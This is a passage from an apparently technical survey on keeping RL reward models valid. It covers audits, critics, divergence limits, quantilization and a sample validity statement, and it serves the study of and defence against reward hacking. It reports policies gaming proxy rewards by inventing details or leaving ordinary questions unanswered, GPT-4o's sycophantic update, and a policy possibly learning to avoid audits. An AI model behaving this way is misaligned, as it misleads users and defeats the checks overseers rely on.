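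Adversarial search selects responses that are likely to be bad, so its success rate does not estimate how often the reward model fails in use. For the same reason, the 3/n bound does not apply when the search finds nothing. A failed search shows only that this method, with this second reward model, found no more failures. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method will miss responses that both reward models overrate. A successful search gives a lower limit on the reward model's worst error, but Wahi's guarantee for KL-limited optimization requires an upper limit, which no search can provide.

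### Auditing during training

An audit compares the reward model with a better judge on the policy's current responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits on policies and proxy reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. As the better judge, they used a gold reward, which was the average score of two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Every 10 training steps, the policy answered 500 held-out prompts and all the reward models scored the answers.

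Wang and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale and borrowed the term "rent" from economics for proxy reward that the gold reward does not support. Their main measure is

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the apparent gain does not appear in the gold reward. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Across four combinations of policy and proxy, the final index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. The gold reward levelled off and hardly fell, so a developer who waited for it to decline would have missed most of the problem.

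The audits also show that two reward models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Two of the proxies, built on Qwen and Llama models, each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% to 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so 17% to 30% of the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21% before training. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy gave high scores to advice on how to look up the answer.

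In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues used the audits to change the reward. Each response had a probability p of an audit. Without one, it earned the proxy reward as usual. With one, it earned

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine, and the tolerance is the level of rent that only a tenth of the original policy's responses exceeded. Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, so its rent is 1.5, and the tolerance is 1. With F = 5 an audited response earns 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. With F = 50 it earns −24.5.

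They held the expected fine, p × F, at 1. Two judges from another model family compared the final policy's responses with the original policy's.

| Audits | Fine (F) | Gold checks in 600 steps | Win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 67.2% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | about 61,000 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 20 | about 25,000 | 73.1% |

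Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Noise seems to be part of the reason, because one large fine can dominate a training update. The rare audits also cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges saw almost no improvement. Once the gold reward is part of training, the policy can learn to raise it without getting better, so a developer needs another judge to measure the result.

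Targeted audits checked responses that the main proxy scored much higher than a second proxy did. They were no more effective per thousand checks than random audits. The audit threshold initially selected 5% of responses, but that share rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. A slight excess of responses fell just below the threshold, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

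Random audits also give an unbiased estimate of the current failure rate, though not a precise one. Each training step produced 512 responses, so a 5% audit rate checks about 26. If all 26 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%. Pooling 100 steps of clean audits lowers the bound to about 0.12%, but this bound applies to the average failure rate of 100 different policies, and the latest could be much worse.

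These experiments used small models, and the gold reward came from a pair of learned models. Judges from the other family agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs. Larger policies might find errors that the proxy and gold models share.

### Testing value models

A value model forecasts the reward an unfinished response will earn, so a developer can test it by finishing the response and comparing the result with the forecast. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, did this for mathematics. They had the policy complete each partial solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the true value. Then they compared it with the forecasts of two kinds of value model, or critic. A standard critic outputs a number in one pass, while a generative critic reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

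Both critics were trained on problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. The table gives their mean squared errors on new problems from that dataset and from three others.

| Problems | Shift from training | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
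| GPQA (graduate-level science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The generative critic was more accurate on every set of problems, and its advantage grew from 20% on familiar problems to about 50% on AIME and GPQA. But neither critic's error rose steadily as the problems moved further from the training distribution. Both critics did worst on the mildest shift, and both did better on AIME than on the training distribution.

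The difficulty of the problems may explain this. Even after reinforcement learning, the policies in this study solved only 25% to 30% of AIME problems, so the starting policy probably failed from most partial solutions. A critic that gives them low forecasts will have a small error even if it cannot follow the reasoning. A developer should therefore compare a critic's error with that of always guessing the average value for the same problems. Otherwise, a critic that has learned only that success is rare could look valid on hard problems.

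Training the policy can also make a critic wrong, even on familiar problems, because the correct forecast depends on the policy. Suppose the starting policy completes a half-written answer correctly 30% of the time, and the trained policy does so 60% of the time. A critic that forecasts 0.3 was right before training but is 0.3 too low afterward, although the text is the same. A fixed reward model that scores finished answers does not have this problem, because the quality of a finished answer does not depend on which policy wrote it.

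Shan and colleagues found that a model's general ability does not make up for a lack of information about the policy. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.164 when it saw only the problem and the partial solution. Telling it the policy's size and average success rate, and asking it to infer the policy's ability from the text, reduced the error to 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual results reached 0.051. During reinforcement learning, Shan and colleagues keep training the critic alongside the policy and update the success rate in the critic's prompt.

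The dataset comparison changed the problems but used critics trained for the starting policy, so it does not measure how far a critic falls behind the policy during training. A developer could measure this by repeating the completion test at intervals on partial responses from the current policy. In mathematics, this requires only computing time and an answer key. If a reward model scores the completed responses, the test measures how well the critic predicts those scores, so a critic could pass even if the scores don't reflect what people want.

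How much a critic's errors matter depends on how the critic is used. Shan and colleagues argue that critics resist reward hacking because reinforcement learning uses the critic's forecast as a baseline, subtracting it from the final reward to see whether a response did better than expected. Errors in a baseline make learning noisier without changing which policy is best. But if a developer uses the critic to decide which unfinished responses to continue, selection favours the ones it overrates, as in best-of-n. In a test of picking the best of eight continuations, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the standard critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

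### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had passed most of the company's tests.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

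Before OpenAI released the update, fixed evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

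A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. A policy that had learned to please raters would do well in such a trial because of the fault the trial needed to detect. The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

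In Wang and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy did not grow during training. Their proxies neither penalized nor rewarded agreement with a user's mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that sycophancy would grow if the reward model rewarded such agreement, and OpenAI's account of user ratings is consistent with that prediction.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the trial results look good.

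## What to do at the edge of the valid region

A developer who suspects that a policy is leaving the reward model's domain of validity can constrain the policy, ask a better judge about the doubtful outputs, or gather the evidence needed to trust the reward model on a wider range of outputs. Pessimistic scoring, such as the penalty that Yu and colleagues apply to unfamiliar responses, is one way to constrain the policy. It requires an uncertainty estimate for every output, whereas limiting the new policy's divergence from the old one requires only each output's probability under both.

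### Limits that restrain rare outputs

KL divergence puts a low price on making a very rare output common. The chi-squared divergence puts a much higher price on it. It equals the average coverage coefficient minus one:

χ² = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

The coverage coefficient limits a reward model's average error under a new policy, so a limit on χ² also limits that error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prefer χ² for this reason in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

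If a developer maximizes E[r] − (β/2)·χ², the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL penalty multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β) instead. The two rules nearly agree when scores differ little, but one grows in a straight line and the other exponentially. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million bad response that took over 99% of the output under a KL penalty, thanks to a lead of 1.84 points, would make up only 19 in a million under a chi-squared penalty.

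Huang, Zhan and colleagues added the penalty to a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, with a one-line change to the standard formula. They prove that the trained policy competes with any policy the data covers well. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of true rewards, so a range of four points multiplies it by about 3,000. The bound shows which policies the method can compete with, but it is too loose to provide a number for a validity claim.

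Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the same penalty without training. Their algorithm draws n responses, calculates λ from their scores and β, and picks a response with probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds λ. For four responses scoring 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 with β = 0.2, λ is 0.4. The first response has a 75% chance of selection, the second 25%, and the others none. In best-of-n, raising n improves the candidates but also increases the risk of exploiting the reward model's errors. Here β controls that risk, so extra draws cannot push the result below a guaranteed level.

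The researchers compared best-of-n with the chi-squared method on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered one language model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised it by 12% to 13%. The chi-squared method did better in eight of twelve such comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the best β for each comparison.

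### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the chi-squared divergence into a guarantee that does not require knowing the reward model's worst error. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's outputs, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

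For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, the right-hand side stays positive up to n = 21 when the correlation is 0.8, but only up to n = 5 when it is 0.5.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of ρ. In the harmful-answer example, where one answer in a thousand has a true reward of −5 and a score of 5, the correlation is 0.963. The inequality then guarantees an improvement over the reference policy up to about n = 87, though the real improvement lasts until about n = 250. But a developer who labelled 300 ordinary answers would have a 74% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In that case, the measured correlation would be 1, and the inequality would appear to guarantee an improvement at every n.

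In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their method did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. However, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward on outputs that the reference policy never produces, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

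For a system that acts over many steps, such as a chat assistant in a long conversation, the limit has to cover the situations it reaches as well as its individual choices. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed any single decision, but it took glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual decisions did not improve on the starting policy, but penalizing changes in the situations reached improved on it greatly.

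### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Quantilization directly caps how often a system produces each output. The system ranks the outputs of an ordinary distribution, such as things a person might do, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor developed the idea, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes it.

Quantilization chooses at random from the top fraction q of answers, as ranked by the reward model. Each answer becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor. If ordinary answers cause an average of 2 pence of harm, a random choice from the top tenth causes at most 20 pence on average. This limit holds however bad the ranking is, provided harm is never negative. Best-of-10 has the same limit, but its answers are at the 91st percentile on average, compared with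 the 95th for quantilization. A developer can implement quantilization by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing at random among the top 100.

The bound is relative to the ordinary distribution. If one in a thousand ordinary answers is disastrous, one in a hundred of the top tenth may be. Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply across turns. A system that picks from the top tenth at each of five turns can make a particular conversation 100,000 times as likely.

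Robotics experiments support not always choosing the top-scoring candidate. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulator score 75 candidate actions for a robot arm across 60 simulated tasks. They deliberately made the simulator exaggerate the arm's movements. Without selection, the arm completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Always choosing the top candidate raised this to 47.8%, and a rule that usually chose high-scoring candidates, but not always the highest, raised it to 52.2%. A rule that followed the scores much less closely lost most of the gain.

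The best setting differed between kinds of simulator error, so a developer needs outside evidence to choose it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes an algorithm that finds the setting from responses with both proxy and true scores. The algorithm needs a set of trusted scores for every new combination of policy and reward model.

### What tight limits give up

These limits depend on how often the reference policy produces an output, regardless of why it is rare, so they hold back rare good solutions as well as rare exploits. Suppose the reference policy finds an elegant solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilization from the top tenth can raise that to at most once in 1,000, while best-of-10,000 with a perfectly reliable check would return the solution 63% of the time.

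Laidlaw and colleagues measured this drawback in simulations with hand-written proxy rewards. They also trained a policy on the true reward, which shows how much improvement was possible. The table gives true reward in each task's own units, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, chi-squared limit | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain achieved with the limit |
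|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.7 | −2.65 | 16% |

The limit prevented disaster in all three tasks, but it also prevented most of the possible improvement in the pandemic task, probably because the best policies there were very different from the starting one. These results also come from the limit strength that worked best for each task. In a fourth experiment, on a language model, the gold reward started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 without a limit. It reached 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty, which is the stricter of the two.

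For long texts, harmless changes quickly use up a chi-squared budget because the coefficients multiply across tokens. If a new policy has a coefficient of only 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, which a change of tone could produce, the coefficient for the whole response is about 17,000. So a chi-squared penalty can be useful in training even when the resulting policy is far outside the range where the guarantee is meaningful.

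### Sending doubtful cases to a better judge

A developer can keep a fast reward model for most outputs and get a better judgment where that model's uncertainty is high. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send uncertain pairs to a language model that reasons before it decides. On benchmarks, this clearly beat sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and it also improved the policies they trained.

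Suppose a reward model ranks 55% of its most uncertain pairs correctly and 84% of the rest, and the uncertain pairs make up 30% of the total. If a stronger judge is right 90% of the time, sending it the uncertain pairs raises overall accuracy from 75% to 86%, compared with 80% for sending it the same number of pairs chosen at random. But about four fifths of the remaining errors are on pairs where the reward model was confident. Optimization can exploit those errors too, so the judge should also check a random sample of the confident pairs.

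Khattar and colleagues found the same weakness in their robots. They discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then counted the decisions where the chosen action was still unsafe. The count rose from 95 with five candidate actions to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that these unsafe actions were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save computation with a generative reward model. The model answers several times with different sampling settings, and the system accepts the most common answer if at least 80% agree. Otherwise the same model reasons at length, and a small scoring network chooses among the results. About 58% of benchmark questions needed no long reasoning. Because the method uses no outside judge, the system accepts any mistake that the model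 makes every time. The method is therefore better suited to questions that are hard for the model than to questions it consistently gets wrong.

### When people cannot supply the answer

The most trusted judge is usually a person, and asking more people helps if their mistakes are random. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) puts ordinary disagreement between annotators at about 25%. It cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-n results got worse beyond n = 16 with that much label noise. If each person independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of a group of nine picks it 95% of the time.

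Adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate when people cannot judge the output. If a fluent but wrong answer wins over 60% of people, it wins a majority of nine 73% of the time. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models learn to look good under evaluation, and their reward hacking rarely looks like total collapse. The remedy is to change what raters can see. A rater with the customer's order record can tell whether a promised refund is due, and one who checks a week later can tell whether it arrived. For a long legal argument or a large program, there may be no such easy check.

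Better information does not help where people have no settled preference, because there is no right answer to collect. A developer can detect some of these cases by asking the same question in different words and checking whether the answers change. Someone then has to choose a rule, for example for whether the assistant should apologize for a delay the company did not cause, and record it as a decision. Averaging the unstable ratings instead would hide that anyone had made a choice.

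### Extending the region

Collecting new judgments on the current policy's outputs can extend the domain to new kinds of response. In the harmful-answer example, 200 ordinary answers would include no harmful ones 82% of the time, while 200 answers selected by best-of-100 would include about 19 harmful ones. Because optimization has already made the error common in these outputs, a modest number of labels is enough to correct it. Adding more labels on ordinary outputs would raise the useful KL budget only logarithmically.

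Huang and colleagues (2024) report that methods which keep collecting feedback during training reduce overoptimization, but that the feedback is costly and in many settings impractical. Refitting the reward model also makes earlier evidence out of date, so the developer has to measure the correlation, calibration and novelty thresholds again. The developer should also rerun the old tests, since a model can lose accuracy on ordinary responses while it learns about unusual ones.

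Another approach is to work out what people were trying to achieve and apply the reward to new cases accordingly. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, do this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag. The method has three steps:

1. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, and writes down a likely intent, such as "pack art supplies".
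2. When the robot meets a new object, the language model matches it to an object from training that serves the same intent, or marks it as irrelevant.
3. The original reward model scores the scene as if it contained the matched object.

The robot therefore treats modelling clay like a paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush, although the word "toothbrush" is more similar to "paintbrush". In simulations with more than 50 new objects, GIFT was better than methods based on appearance or wording at predicting which of two movements a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on two harder tasks and by 7% on two easier ones. It also worked on a physical robot arm in two tasks.

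Amin and colleagues prove that matching changes the reward only slightly if the matched scenes are similar enough. But the proof compares the new score with the one the learned reward model would have given the unfamiliar scene, and they describe that score as unreliable. A small difference therefore does not show that either score is right. The result also depends on the inferred intent, and one demonstration can fit several intents. For example, clay belongs in the bag if the intent is "pack art supplies", but not if it is "set aside painting supplies". GIFT does not yet abstain when the inferred intent is uncertain. Because it writes the intent in plain words, a person could confirm or correct it before the robot acts, which takes less work than labelling every new object.

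### A sample validity statement

Suppose an online shop uses a reward model to train a customer-support assistant. The reward model's validity statement might read as follows. The numbers in both tables are illustrative.

| Entry | Statement | Support that today's methods can give |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Scoring replies while reinforcement learning trains the assistant from reference policy P. The statement does not cover blocking single replies or scoring other systems. | Complete, since the developer sets the use |
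| Prompts | English questions about orders, deliveries and refunds, in conversations of up to four turns. Legal threats and medical questions are outside. | Good, if the developer tests the filter that sorts questions |
| Raters | Three trained support staff per comparison, who can see the order record and the refund rules. | Good for anything staff can check |
| Background conditions | The March 2026 refund rules apply. At least 95% of the assistant's claims about orders are correct. | Good for each listed condition, none for missing ones |
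| Tolerance | The model agrees with unanimous raters on at least 80% of pairs of current replies. At most 0.5% of replies contain a serious error, such as promising a refund that the rules forbid. | Good at the time of an audit, for errors that raters recognize |
| Divergence budget | 5 nats of KL per conversation, with the same training method. In a pilot run, ratings rose until 7 nats. | Moderate, since it depends on one run |
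| Audits | Raters check 600 random replies from the current policy every 50 training steps. | Good for that policy, weaker between audits |

Each alarm leads to a fixed action:

| Alarm | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 5 nats | Stop, and keep the last version that passed an audit |
| Novelty | More than 3% of replies lie beyond a distance that 1% of P's replies exceed | Pause, have raters compare 200 of these replies, and resume if the model agrees with them on 80% |
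| Uncertainty | Members of an ensemble disagree about a pair | Send the pair to a stronger judge, and to raters if its verdict changes when the replies swap places |
| Unsupported reward | Raters' scores show less than 70% of the gain in proxy reward | Stop, collect 2,000 comparisons of current replies, refit the model and set a new budget |
| Wrong facts | More than 15 of 200 checked claims about orders are wrong | Stop, and add a check against the order record to the reward |
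| Serious error | One in an audit | Withdraw this version and search for similar replies |
| Unstable ratings | Raters reverse over 20% of their own verdicts on one type of question | Exclude that type until managers set a rule |
| Rule change | Any change to the refund rules | Suspend the statement for refund questions until new tests pass |

Each audit needs 600 replies because, if none contains a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%, which is the tolerance. A single error raises the bound to about 0.8%, so the developer has to withdraw that version. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.1%, one fifth of the tolerance, would fail 45% of its audits. To pass nine audits in ten, it could make only one serious error in about 5,700 replies. A run of 400 steps needs eight audits, which take 480 rater-hours in total if three raters spend two minutes each on every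 reply.

No theorem supports the 5-nat budget. A policy at that distance has a chi-squared divergence of at least 147. At that divergence and a correlation of 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality would guarantee an improvement only if the average score had risen by more than seven standard deviations. The budget is based on observations of one training method, so a different method would need its own pilot run.

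The novelty threshold is also less certain than it looks, because we can measure how many bad replies it catches only for the kinds the tests include.

The list of background conditions is the hardest entry to defend. If a courier strike made the usual delivery times wrong, the reward model would keep favouring replies that quoted them. Those replies would still resemble the training data, the ensemble members would still agree, and the KL divergence would not change. The fact check would catch the problem only if someone had thought in advance to compare the quoted times with actual deliveries.
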